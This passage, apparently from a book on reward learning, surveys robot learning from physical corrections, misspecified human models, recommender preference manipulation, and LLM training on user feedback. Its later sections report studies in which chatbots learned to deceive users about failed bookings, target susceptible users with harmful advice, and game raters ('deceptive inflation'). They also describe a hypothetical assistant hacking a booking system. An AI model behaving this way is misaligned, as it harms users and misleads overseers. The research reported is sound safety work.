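In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) proved that, under certain conditions, a very capable system maximising a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes tends to cause catastrophe unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. Simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, so the danger comes from the system's competence. Running IRD once doesn't obviously avoid this problem, since the robot's average estimate is itself a fixed reward function, and so is its step-by-step worst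 case. Marklund and colleagues propose limiting the system's capabilities, and they proved that the right limit both prevents catastrophe and leads to valuable outcomes.

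## Learning from people who push the robot

A designer can answer questions about a reward function while a robot is still in the lab. Once the robot is carrying mugs around a kitchen, the person next to it is more likely to grab the arm and push. Engineers usually handle this with impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to its planned path. The arm yields to a push, which keeps the person safe, and then returns to the path. The controller treats the push as a disturbance, like an accidental bump, so if the arm is carrying a mug too high above the table, the person has to hold it down for the rest of the trip.

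Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues argued in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017) that people usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong. The robot had already picked the best path for its objective, so the objective must be wrong, and the push is evidence about the right one. Earlier methods learned from corrected paths, but only to do better on the next attempt. Their method changes the objective during the task and immediately plans a new path. The paper appeared at a robotics conference, but CHAI announced it on its website, and the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder of AI safety research, helped pay for the work.

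### From a push to a new weight

Bajcsy and her colleagues start with a problem close to an assistance game. The reward is a weighted sum of features minus a penalty for the person's effort, and only the person knows the weights. They assume the person's pushes follow the Boltzmann model. Solving this problem exactly takes far too long for an arm that has to respond while someone is holding it, so they simplify it. Their software keeps a single best estimate of the weights instead of a probability distribution. It also plans as if it were about to learn the true weights. Unlike Sadigh's probing car, it therefore never acts just to find out what the person wants.

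A push affects one point on the path, but the reward depends on the whole path. The software therefore estimates the path that the person had in mind:

intended path = planned path + μ × A⁻¹ × push

Here the push is a list of forces that is zero except at the moment of contact, μ sets how far the path bends, and the matrix A determines how a change at one point spreads to its neighbours. Suppose the path has five points between a fixed start and a fixed end, and A penalises differences between the shifts of neighbouring points. If a push lowers the middle point by 1 unit, the points on either side of it drop by ⅔ and the next two by ⅓. The total height of the path falls by 3 units. (The 2017 experiments used a version of A based on acceleration, which gives a smoother curve.)

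The software then compares the features of the two paths:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of intended path − features of planned path)

This rule is for rewards; for costs, the first plus sign becomes a minus. If the cost weight on the mug's height is 0.2 and the step size α is 0.1, the push changes the weight to 0.2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.5. The weight is now two and a half times as large, so the arm carries the mug lower for the rest of the trip. It will also carry later mugs lower if the software keeps the new weight, though Bajcsy and colleagues left open when a robot should apply what it has learned to a new task.

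The rule comes from Bayes' rule with some approximations. The prior is a normal distribution around the initial weights θ₀, with variance α. After one push, the most probable weights θ are those that maximise

θ · (features of intended path − features of planned path) − |θ − θ₀|² ÷ 2α

Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives the update, in which the step size is the variance of the prior. A designer who trusts the initial weights should therefore make the step size small. Two older learning methods had used nearly the same rule without deriving it from a model of why people push.

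A simpler robot could adopt the bent path and leave its objective unchanged. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), a longer account of this work, compared the two approaches in a simulation where a person wanted coffee kept away from a laptop. The robot that learned weights avoided the laptop after four corrections, while the one that only bent its path needed more because each push changed the path only locally. Learned weights also carry over within a task, so someone who pushes the arm closer to one table doesn't have to do it again at the next. Another simulation was simple enough to compare the method with one that tracks a full probability distribution, and the shortcuts made little difference (normalised regret of 0.62 against 0.55).

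Bajcsy and her colleagues tested the method on ten people from Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds, using an arm with seven joints. The arm carried a cup in three tasks. It started each one with the wrong objective, so it tilted the cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. The researchers showed participants the right path and asked them to get the arm to follow it with as little pushing as possible. Each person did every task twice with the learning robot and twice with ordinary impedance control.

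With the learning robot, people used less force (F(1,116) = 86.29) and spent less time pushing (F(1,116) = 75.52), and the arm's path was closer to the right one (F(1,116) = 21.85), all with p < 0.0001. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of the task at 5.1, compared with 1.7 for impedance control. They didn't find it more predictable, rating it 4.7, compared with 4.9 for impedance control. One participant said that after a hard enough push it seemed to "fall into another mode". Dragan's work on legible motion dealt with a similar difficulty, because in both cases the person has to guess what is going on inside the robot from how it moves.

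These are large effects for a study of ten people, but the tasks suited the method. In each task, the robot's objective had only two features, speed and the one that needed correcting. The software adjusted only the second, so a push could hardly teach the robot anything else.

### Pushes that change too much

With more features, a push can change things the person meant to leave alone. Suppose someone lowers the mug by 3 units and accidentally tilts it by 1, and the cost weight on tilting is 0.4. The rule cuts that weight to 0.3, so the arm becomes more likely to spill the coffee, and the person has to push again to correct it.

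In a 2018 follow-up, Bajcsy and her colleagues had the robot update only the weight on the feature that the push changed most. In this example, that feature is height, so the weight on tilting stays at 0.4. Losey and colleagues simulated a clumsy person who tended to pull the arm towards their own body while lowering it. On average, this person had to correct the original robot at 5.24 time steps and the one-feature version at 3.56.

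Results with 12 real people were less clear. When the height and the angle of the cup were both wrong, the one-feature version learned better weights. When only the height was wrong, it protected the weight on the angle but learned the height less accurately, perhaps because it sometimes picked the wrong feature to update. The two versions didn't differ significantly in how long or how hard people pushed. Participants thought the one-feature version was less likely to learn the wrong thing, but the researchers had told them how each version worked.

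Both versions treat each push as separate evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) argues that a robot loses information this way, because people often need several connected corrections to fix a complicated movement.

### When the robot has no feature for what the person wants

A worse problem arises when the person cares about something that isn't on the robot's list of features. Suppose the only feature is distance from the table, and someone turns the mug upright to stop it spilling. Their hand also moves the arm slightly up or down, so the software changes the weight on that distance. The next push changes it again, perhaps in the other direction. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which this made the arm's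 path oscillate. Keeping a full probability distribution over the weights doesn't help, because Bayes' rule only divides the probability among the robot's hypotheses, even if all of them are wrong.

Bobu and her colleagues, including Fisac and Dragan, detected this by estimating β, which designers usually fix in advance. The estimate is high when some set of weights makes a person's behaviour look sensible, and low when none does, because the person then seems to be acting at random. A low estimate therefore suggests that the robot's model is missing something.

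For pushes, they found a quick way to estimate β. The software calculates the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features it knows about, and compares it with the actual push:

β = k ÷ (2λ × (|actual push|² − |smallest push|²))

Here k is the number of joints that the person can push and λ is the penalty for effort. Suppose k is 7, λ is 1 and the squared size of the push is 10. If the person pushed almost straight down, the smallest push that lowers the mug as much might have a squared size of 9, so β is 3.5. If they mostly twisted the arm's wrist, the smallest such push might have a squared size of 1, so β is about 0.4.

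The software uses pushes from people whose intentions the researchers knew to convert this estimate into a probability that one of its features explains the push. It then scales the update by that probability. If the probability is 10%, the weight on height in the mug example rises from 0.2 to 0.23 instead of to 0.5.

In a study with 12 people, this robot did as well as the ordinary one when it had the relevant feature. When it didn't, it had significantly lower regret than the ordinary robot (p = 0.001), and participants noticed less unintended learning. They didn't think it was better at completing the task as they wanted, which makes sense, because ignoring a confusing push doesn't tell the robot what the person meant.

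The test can also miss a problem. Bobu and her colleagues asked people to demonstrate carrying coffee while keeping it away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from the body. From one starting position, the estimated β was correctly low. From another, some paths also happened to avoid a laptop, and the robot confidently inferred from them that people were protecting the laptop.

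The method can also raise a false alarm. When people demonstrated keeping a cup close to the table, most of them lowered it gradually, while the best path according to the robot's feature dropped straight to the table and stayed there. Although the robot had the right feature, a single demonstration looked poorly explained. All 12 together were enough for the robot to find the right weight. A low β can mean that a feature is missing or that the robot has the wrong model of how people act, and the method can't distinguish between the two.

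Bobu and colleagues also pointed out that the test gets weaker as the robot's set of hypotheses gets richer. If the reward function is a large neural network, some setting of its weights can explain almost any single push, so the robot needs a lot of varied input before it can tell that none of its hypotheses is right.

### Teaching the missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a robot that detects a missing feature asks the person about it directly, using "feature traces". To teach the robot about the laptop, the person holds the arm above it, then moves the arm away until they are comfortable with the distance. They repeat this in several directions and from several heights. The robot could instead ask for full demonstrations and train a neural network on them, but it would then have to work out both what matters and how much it matters.

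The feature's value should start high and fall along each trace. The software trains a small neural network to reproduce this pattern. It applies the Boltzmann formula to each pair of points, using the feature's value in place of the reward.

A trace of 39 points, about the average in the experiments, contains 39 × 38 ÷ 2 = 741 pairs, so ten traces give more than 7,000 training examples. Other examples train the network to give the starting points of all traces about the same value, and to do likewise for the end points. The software then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, returns to the push that it couldn't explain and applies the usual update, so the person doesn't have to repeat the push.

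At first, the researchers themselves gave the traces, on a real arm. In three tasks, the method learned a more accurate reward than a neural network trained by IRL on the same number of demonstrations, even though the demonstrations were longer than the traces. The method became more accurate with more traces, but the IRL network didn't reliably improve with more demonstrations.

They then recruited 12 people new to the method, who had to drag a simulated arm with a cursor because of the pandemic. The features these novices taught were much closer in quality to the experts' features than to random ones. Rewards built from the novices' features also beat the IRL network, even though its demonstrations came from experts using the real arm.

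These participants knew which feature they were meant to teach. Someone who pushes the arm away because it makes them uneasy may not know what the feature is, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledged that people might not know how to teach something as abstract as comfort. The researchers also made the task easier by giving the network either positions or orientations, since it picked up spurious patterns when it had both. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extended the method to robots that learn a reward before they start work, and again found that learning the important features first takes less data and gives a reward that works better in new situations.

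### Corrections and off switches as choices

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, the scheme by Jeon and colleagues that treats every kind of input as a Boltzmann choice, puts pushes and the off switch on the same footing as comparisons and demonstrations:

| Input | The person's options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two motions on show | That motion |
| Demonstration | Every motion the person could have shown | That motion |
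| Correction | Every way of displacing the arm at that moment | The planned path, bent to pass through the new position |
| Off switch | Pressing it or doing nothing | Stopping where it is, or finishing the planned path |

For a correction, the bent path comes from the same formula that Bajcsy used. The probability of a push is then

P(push) = exp(β × reward of the path bent by that push) ÷ the sum of exp(β × reward) over the paths bent by every possible push

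The off switch works the same way, but with two options. Suppose a robot is about to carry coffee over a laptop. Reaching the table is worth 1, and crossing the laptop subtracts 3 if the person minds and nothing if they don't. Finishing the path is therefore worth −2 if they mind and 1 if they don't, while stopping is worth 0. At β = 1, someone who minds presses the switch with probability 88%, and someone who doesn't presses it with probability 27%. If both were equally likely beforehand, a press raises the probability that the person minds to 77%. The off-switch game was about whether the robot would let someone press the switch, whereas here the robot learns from the press so that it can avoid the same mistake next time.

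The scheme also covers spoken corrections. If a person tells a robot "Do not go into the water", the robot could obey literally by standing still. But the person could have told it to stay where it was, and since they didn't, they probably want it to go somewhere. Linguists already had a model of this kind of reasoning, and Jeon and colleagues showed that their own formula reproduces it.

### What the common formula adds

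For comparisons and demonstrations, the scheme only restates existing methods in new notation. Some other methods have to be changed to fit it. To infer preferences from the state of a room, for example, Jeon's version averages the rewards of the possible pasts and then applies the exponential, while the original method adds up the probabilities of those pasts, so the two give different answers.

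But putting everything in the same terms also allows new calculations. If a person gives a demonstration, then a push, then presses the off switch, the robot can multiply the three probabilities to get a combined estimate. It can also work out which kind of input to ask for next. In simulations on small grids, demonstrations were the most informative at first, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. The formula therefore provides a reason for the order that Palan and Landolfi's group at Stanford had already chosen by hand.

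The most original prediction is that people reveal something by choosing one kind of input over another. Suppose a robot is heading through lava towards a goal, and a person can either push it or switch it off. If every push would still take it through lava, a person who wants to avoid lava will switch it off. If a push would get it around the lava, a person who pushes instead is also showing that they want it to reach the goal. In simulations, a robot that took this into account learned more from the same input and had lower regret. But when the simulated person picked the kind of input at random, the robot did considerably worse if it assumed the choice was meaningful.

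The scheme makes predictions, but Jeon and colleagues tested them only on simulated people who followed the Boltzmann formula. Predictions about real people would also be hard to refute, because a designer can always explain behaviour that doesn't fit by saying that the person was choosing from a different set of options. The scheme is more useful as a method for designing software, because it requires the designer to state assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden.

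*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) objects that combining inputs in this way requires the robot to know something beforehand about the tasks the person might have in mind. The alternative at the time was reinforcement learning, which is hard to use while someone is holding the robot's arm.

### Corrections in Minecraft and in text

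Losey and colleagues noted that the most general version of their problem is an assistance game. AssistanceZero, the 2025 Minecraft assistant that lowered its walls after a player removed a single block, comes closer to solving the full game. Its designers didn't have to specify how far a correction should spread, which Bajcsy did with the matrix A, because the assistant had learned in training what houses tend to look like.

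Users who edit a language model's draft correct it in a similar way. In Jeon's terms, their options are all the edits they could have made, and each edit stands for the draft it would produce. Someone who deletes the greeting from an email may want shorter emails or less formal ones, or may just know the recipient well. Text has no obvious counterpart to A to determine how far the change should spread, and a system that updates every preference consistent with the edit will learn things the user didn't intend.

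A language model can describe almost any preference in words, so it is less likely than a robot arm to lack the relevant feature. For the same reason, it can find some explanation for almost any edit, so a test like Bobu's would rarely detect a misunderstanding.

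## Wrong models of people, from reward inference to manipulative chatbots

The Boltzmann model allows for random slips, but many human mistakes are systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late. People often underestimate how long a task will take, and software that accounted for this could correct for it. Software that instead attributed the student's behaviour to a strong preference for immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

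Dragan's lab studied wrong models of people first in small simulated worlds and later in recommender systems and chatbots. A robot with a wrong model of a person may fetch the wrong cup. A chatbot trained on its users' approval can learn to exploit their weaknesses.

### Learning biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour instead of specifying them in advance. They treated behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planning algorithm, which turns the reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann had proved in 2018 that no amount of behaviour is enough to separate the two. Someone who walks to a café every morning may like coffee and plan well, or may hate coffee and always pick the worst available action.

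The software therefore needed extra assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and represented the planning algorithm with a neural network. When they knew the person's true reward in some tasks, they trained the network on those tasks until it reproduced the person's choices. They then kept the network fixed and adjusted the reward in each new task until the network's output matched what the person did. When they knew none of the rewards, they started with a network trained on optimal behaviour and adjusted it and the rewards together.

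They tested this on random grids with 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to a small reward on the way to a larger one, and some misjudged how likely a move was to go wrong. The software planned with the reward it had inferred, and the researchers measured how much of the maximum true reward it collected:

| Model of the demonstrator | Average share of maximum reward |
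|---|---|
| Assumed to be optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed to be Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learned, with no rewards known | 86.4% |

Learning the biases helped, but a neural network is only an approximate planner. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner collected 98.1% of the reward, compared with 86.9% for the network trained with known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, and recommended a middle ground between learning only from data and relying on known facts about human biases. Their results are slightly more favorable to learning than this conclusion. Across all 12 demonstrators, the exact planner averaged only 71.9%, because it collected less than 9% with two of the noisy ones.

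A bias can even make a person's behavior more informative, as long as the software knows about the bias. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a rational person who walks away from a dangerous hole regardless of which nearby reward is larger, and so reveals nothing about the rewards. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the software which one it is.

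### Teaching the robot or just doing the task

In an assistance game, a good teacher gives up some reward to show the robot what matters, and a robot that expects this can learn more from each demonstration. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked what happens when the robot expects the person to be teaching but the person is only doing the task.

Suppose a robot doesn't know whether walking on the grass is allowed, and the grass and pavement routes are equally short. If grass is allowed, a "literal" person, who just wants to reach the goal, is equally likely to take either route. A "pedagogic" person always crosses the grass, to show that it is allowed. The robot sees someone take the pavement. If it started with even odds and assumes the person is literal, the probability that grass is allowed falls to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1), or 33%. If it assumes the person is pedagogic,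 the probability falls to zero. So if grass is allowed and the person is literal, a robot that assumes the person is pedagogic will be certain of the wrong answer half the time.

Milli and Dragan proved that this kind of mistake is worse than the opposite one in any game where the person and the robot share a payoff. A literal robot here is one that assumes a literal person, and a pedagogic robot is one that assumes a pedagogic person. The payoffs rank as follows:

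pedagogic person, pedagogic robot ≥ pedagogic person, literal robot ≥ literal person, literal robot ≥ literal person, pedagogic robot

The proof takes three lines. The outer two inequalities hold because each robot is the best possible partner for the person it assumes. The middle one holds because a pedagogic person, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does.

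They then used demonstrations from 60 people recruited online for an earlier experiment. Each person crossed a grid with tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty. Half the task was the same for everyone, but some participants also earned a bonus based on how well another person did after watching their demonstration. These "teachers" visited more of the safe colours and sometimes walked over them in loops.

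The literal robot did better than the pedagogic one even with the teachers, although that difference was not significant. One reason is that many teachers didn't teach as the pedagogic model predicted, and it described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. In simulations with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the gap, since a pedagogic robot with 90% accuracy would still have done better than the literal one.

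Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of the teachers didn't help. A model can be better at predicting what people do but worse at inferring what they want, as a version of Milli and Dragan's example shows. Suppose three people don't mind a robot on the grass and six do. Of the three, two cross the grass and one takes the pavement. Of the six, two take the pavement and four make a wide detour. An accurate model gives both groups a ⅓ chance of taking the pavement. An inaccurate one gives ⅓ to people who don't mind and ⅔ to people who do. If the robot starts with even odds that someone minds and then sees them on the pavement, the accurate model leaves its estimate at 50%. The inaccurate model raises it to 67%, which is right (two of the three people on the pavement mind), but only because its error cancels out the error in the robot's prior.

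### How accurate a human model has to be

No model of people will ever be perfect, so learning rewards from people would be hopeless if small errors in the model could always ruin the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found conditions under which small errors do ruin it and conditions under which they can't. They measured the model's error by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They assumed that the software picks the reward parameters that make the observed actions most likely.

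Their negative result applies to any task with continuous actions, such as turning a dial. For any human model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as you like, but whose true reward is so far from the inferred one that the squared error is more than half the largest possible.

The proof uses a hypothetical person whose behavior differs from the model's predictions in one tiny range. Suppose a dial runs from 0 to 1, and people who want more heat tend to choose higher settings. This person wants almost no heat, but is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a setting within a trillionth of the maximum. They still do so less than once in a thousand tries, so the model is nearly right about them. But if the robot's only observation is one of those tries, it will infer that they want as much heat as possible.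 Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the person's behavior has to differ from the model exactly where the data happens to fall.

The positive result requires both the person's behaviour and the robot's model of it to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. This means that if you plot the logarithm of an action's probability against a reward parameter, the curve always bends downwards by at least some amount c. It can rise to a peak and then fall, but it can't rise again. If making chocolate more rewarding has begun to put someone off vanilla, making it more rewarding still will never bring them back to vanilla. Under this condition,

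average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average divergence between the person and the model

For example, a robot might infer the temperature θ that a person wants from their thermostat settings. It assumes the settings follow a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, which gives c = 1, but the person actually sets the thermostat 2 degrees too high on average. The divergence is 2² ÷ 2 = 2, so the squared error can be at most 4. With plenty of data, the robot's estimate is 2 degrees too high and the squared error is exactly 4. If a better model removes half the bias, the divergence falls to ½ and the squared error to 1.

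The condition fails when a person might do the same thing for two different reasons. In one of Hong's examples, going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. A robot that sees someone go up may rate θ = 1 and θ = 9 as equally plausible, and a tiny error in the human model can then switch its estimate from one to the other. The guarantee also weakens as c gets smaller. For a Boltzmann choice between two options whose rewards differ by θ, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking the better option. At p = 99% this is about 0.01, so the error bound is about 200 times the divergence.

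Hong and colleagues tested the relationship with simulated people who were short-sighted, misunderstood the physics or were still learning the task. They also collected demonstrations from ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players, then changed the robot's human model step by step from near-optimal play towards that imitation. As the model improved, the robot inferred the pad's position more accurately. This is encouraging, but the robot had only one number to infer, and a real designer doesn't have an accurate human model to move towards.

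The guarantee is consistent with Milli and Dragan's finding that a better predictor can be worse at inference. A better model lowers the upper limit on the error, but the error can still rise within that limit.

Dragan presented both results in a 2023 talk, posted as *Optimized Misalignment*, where she also announced that she was joining Google DeepMind. She said log-concavity is probably not true of human behaviour, "but almost". She said she had been trying to model people for a long time with little progress, and hoped that large models' understanding of human behaviour would help.

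### Recommender systems that change what people want

All this work assumes that a person has fixed preferences for the machine to find. Sadigh's cars could change what a driver did, but a system people use every day can also change what they want. According to Brown's report of a lecture from the same year, Dragan connected human irrationality with a study that found Twitter's algorithm can amplify anger and polarization.

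Micah Carroll, a researcher in Dragan's group, studied this in a simulated recommender system. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle. Users picked items with the Boltzmann formula, and their preferences drifted towards whatever they expected the system to offer. They chose more consistently when their preferences pointed in certain directions, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting preferences in those directions. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement moved most users' preferences into one region of the circle. A "myopic" recommender that considered only the next click had a similar but weaker effect.

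To decide whether a change was suspicious, Carroll and colleagues compared it with two reference points: the user's original preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed if the system had shown random items. They trained another recommender to choose items that would score well by both of these standards as well as by the user's current preferences:

| How the items scored | Myopic | Long-term | Long-term with penalty |
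|---|---|---|---|
| By current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By preferences after random items | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Users of the ordinary long-term recommender were the most engaged, but what it showed them had no value by their original preferences. The third recommender avoided this, with about 30% less engagement. Its higher scores in the last two rows are expected because it was trained to raise them.

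A company can't observe its users' preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a neural network to predict how preferences would change, using only records of what users saw and clicked. Its predictions were good enough to rank the recommenders correctly. But it overestimated the score of an unpenalised recommender trained on its predictions, predicting a total of 7.17 on the three measures when the true total was 3.36. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, so it doesn't show how often real recommenders manipulate users. And their penalty discourages every unfamiliar change, including changes that users would later welcome.

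### Which preferences count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) generalized the problem by extending the MDP so that the person's reward parameters θ can change at each step, partly because of what the machine does. A designer then has to decide which version of the person should judge each action.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He initially scores this at −100, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he scores it at +100. If each action is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, showing him conspiracy theories for three steps is worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and the best policy is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained for long-term engagement implicitly use this objective.

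Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him in this case. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his reward function, the best policy under this objective is to keep him one. A therapy chatbot with the same objective might likewise continue to encourage unhealthy thoughts that a patient would otherwise have come to question.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found problems with all of them. Some reward unwanted influence, and others are so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. The mathematics alone can't settle which objective to use, because the same numbers can describe a different situation, such as a child who hates piano lessons and is later very glad of them. The researchers were still cautiously optimistic, since people help one another without a theory of whose preferences count.

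### Chatbots trained on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues studied what happens when developers train a chatbot on its users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that already had safety training. Another language model played the users and rated each conversation from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the chatbot on them, and repeated the process with the new chatbot.

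They set up four situations in which honest or responsible answers would get worse ratings:

| Situation | What users rated highly | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing about an error | Say that a failed booking had worked |
| Advice about a risky activity | Trying it and enjoying it | Leave out the dangers |
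| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme opinions |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem suggested taking medicine from work and selling it. The chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to keep anyone from noticing. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became significantly more harmful.

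Real users wouldn't all reward such answers, so the researchers varied the share who did. In the therapy setting, the chatbot could read a short description of each user, in which the susceptible ones came across as gullible or too dependent on it. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to pick them out and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

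Even a small gain in reward can make targeting susceptible users the best policy. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and a harmful answer raises their ratings by 3 but lowers everyone else's by 6. Giving it to everyone lowers the average rating by 5.82, while giving it only to the susceptible users raises the average by 0.06.

The chatbot learned to identify gullible users without being told who they were. In a follow-up with equal numbers of gullible and other users, it could tell them apart only by their favourite colour, and it learned to target people who liked red. In another, the opening messages were identical, so the chatbot had to work out during the conversation whether a user was gullible. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gullible users and 20% of those with other users.

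### Attempts to stop the manipulation

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data, but this made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. The chatbot did score better on standard safety tests, which made it look safer than it was. The tests were poor at detecting the problem anyway. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original on tests for flattery and toxic language.

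The researchers also used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried four versions of this filter, and none was clearly the best. Filtering often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from lying about failed bookings to talking users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the openly harmful answers, but the chatbot still learned to give such answers from the borderline cases that got through.

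When the researchers let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They call this motivated reasoning, after the human habit of finding arguments for what one already wants to do. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this is weak evidence that the chatbot deliberately planned to manipulate anyone.

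The users were simulated, the researchers had instructed some of them to reward bad advice, and the booking tool failed every time. The study therefore shows what training on approval can produce, but not how often it happens. There is some evidence from real people, specifically paid raters, who are easier to study than users. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that RLHF could make a language model better at convincing people that its wrong answers were right. Paid raters should be harder to exploit than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the individual who will judge its answer.

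### Raters who see only part of what happened

The users in the booking task couldn't see that the booking had failed, so they weren't being irrational. Dragan gave a similar example in her 2024 talk, in which a user asks for a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's name with the user's, and the user sees the reservation and gives a thumbs up.

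*When Your AIs Deceive You*, a 2024 paper by Leon Lang, Dragan, Russell and others, analyses this mathematically. The rater sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest and judges the result accordingly. On average,

value according to raters = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Training raises the value that raters assign to the policy. If the resulting policy has a lower true value than the best policy, it must lead raters to overestimate more or underestimate less, because they rate it at least as highly. Lang and colleagues call the first failure "deceptive inflation" and the second "overjustification", which means giving up real value to make good work look good.

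An assistant that installs software can learn both overjustification and deception. Suppose raters give a blank screen a 3 because it could mean success or failure. A successful installation that prints nothing is really worth 5. Printing a long log wastes some of the user's time and lowers the value to 4, but raters can now see that the installation worked, so they rate it 4. Training therefore favours the log, which is overjustification. If the installation fails, an honest error message is worth 0. Hiding the error is worse for the user, but it leaves a blank screen, which raters give a 3, so training favours deception.

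If the software has an accurate model of what raters can and can't see, it can use that model to infer the reward. Lang and colleagues proved that this is sometimes enough to recover the true reward, but that in other cases some ambiguity remains even with unlimited feedback. Fisac's group at Princeton has tried another option, which is to ask for ratings after people have seen the consequences.

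### A definition of reward hacking

Ratings, clicks and hand-written rewards are all proxies that can stop tracking what people want once a system optimises them. Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Dragan defined this failure in *Correlated Proxies*, also from 2024. They start with a reference policy, such as a chatbot before RLHF, and call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimises such a proxy and gets less true reward than the reference policy.

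The definition leads to a guarantee. Let r be the correlation, and measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) ÷ r

χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy in the situations it reaches and the actions it takes. The square root is the most that the part of the proxy unrelated to the true reward could have contributed to the proxy's rise. If r is 0.8, the proxy has risen by 1.5 and χ² is 4, the true reward has risen by at least (1.5 − 1.2) ÷ 0.8, or about 0.4. If χ² is 25, the lower bound is about −1.9, so the true reward may have fallen.

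Laidlaw and colleagues therefore proposed penalising this divergence during training, whereas RLHF usually penalises the KL divergence between the two policies' choices of action. The new penalty prevented reward hacking better in their experiments, which included RLHF and simulations of traffic and a pandemic.

The choice of divergence matters a great deal for rare behaviour. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users are susceptible, and the original chatbot would give them a harmful answer once in 1,000 conversations. If the new chatbot always gives them one, the KL divergence is only about 0.14, while χ² is about 20. A chi-squared penalty might therefore discourage the targeting in Williams's experiment, though Williams and colleagues didn't test one. The definition of reward hacking could also miss the problem, because it compares average true reward. If a chatbot harms 2% of its users but is slightly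 more useful to the rest, that average may rise, and then the behaviour doesn't count as reward hacking.

### Whether data can replace a model of people

Many language-model developers would say that none of this requires an explicit theory of human behaviour. With enough comparisons, a reward model can learn what people prefer, and a capable language model already knows a lot about human weaknesses. Results from 2025 gave this view some support. The Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models, which have at most 8 billion parameters, were trained on 26 million comparisons that people and language models had selected together. They got the best results of the time on seven standard tests. DeepSeek-R1, released that January, learned much of its reasoning from automatic checks of its answers to mathematics and coding problems, without people judging each answer.

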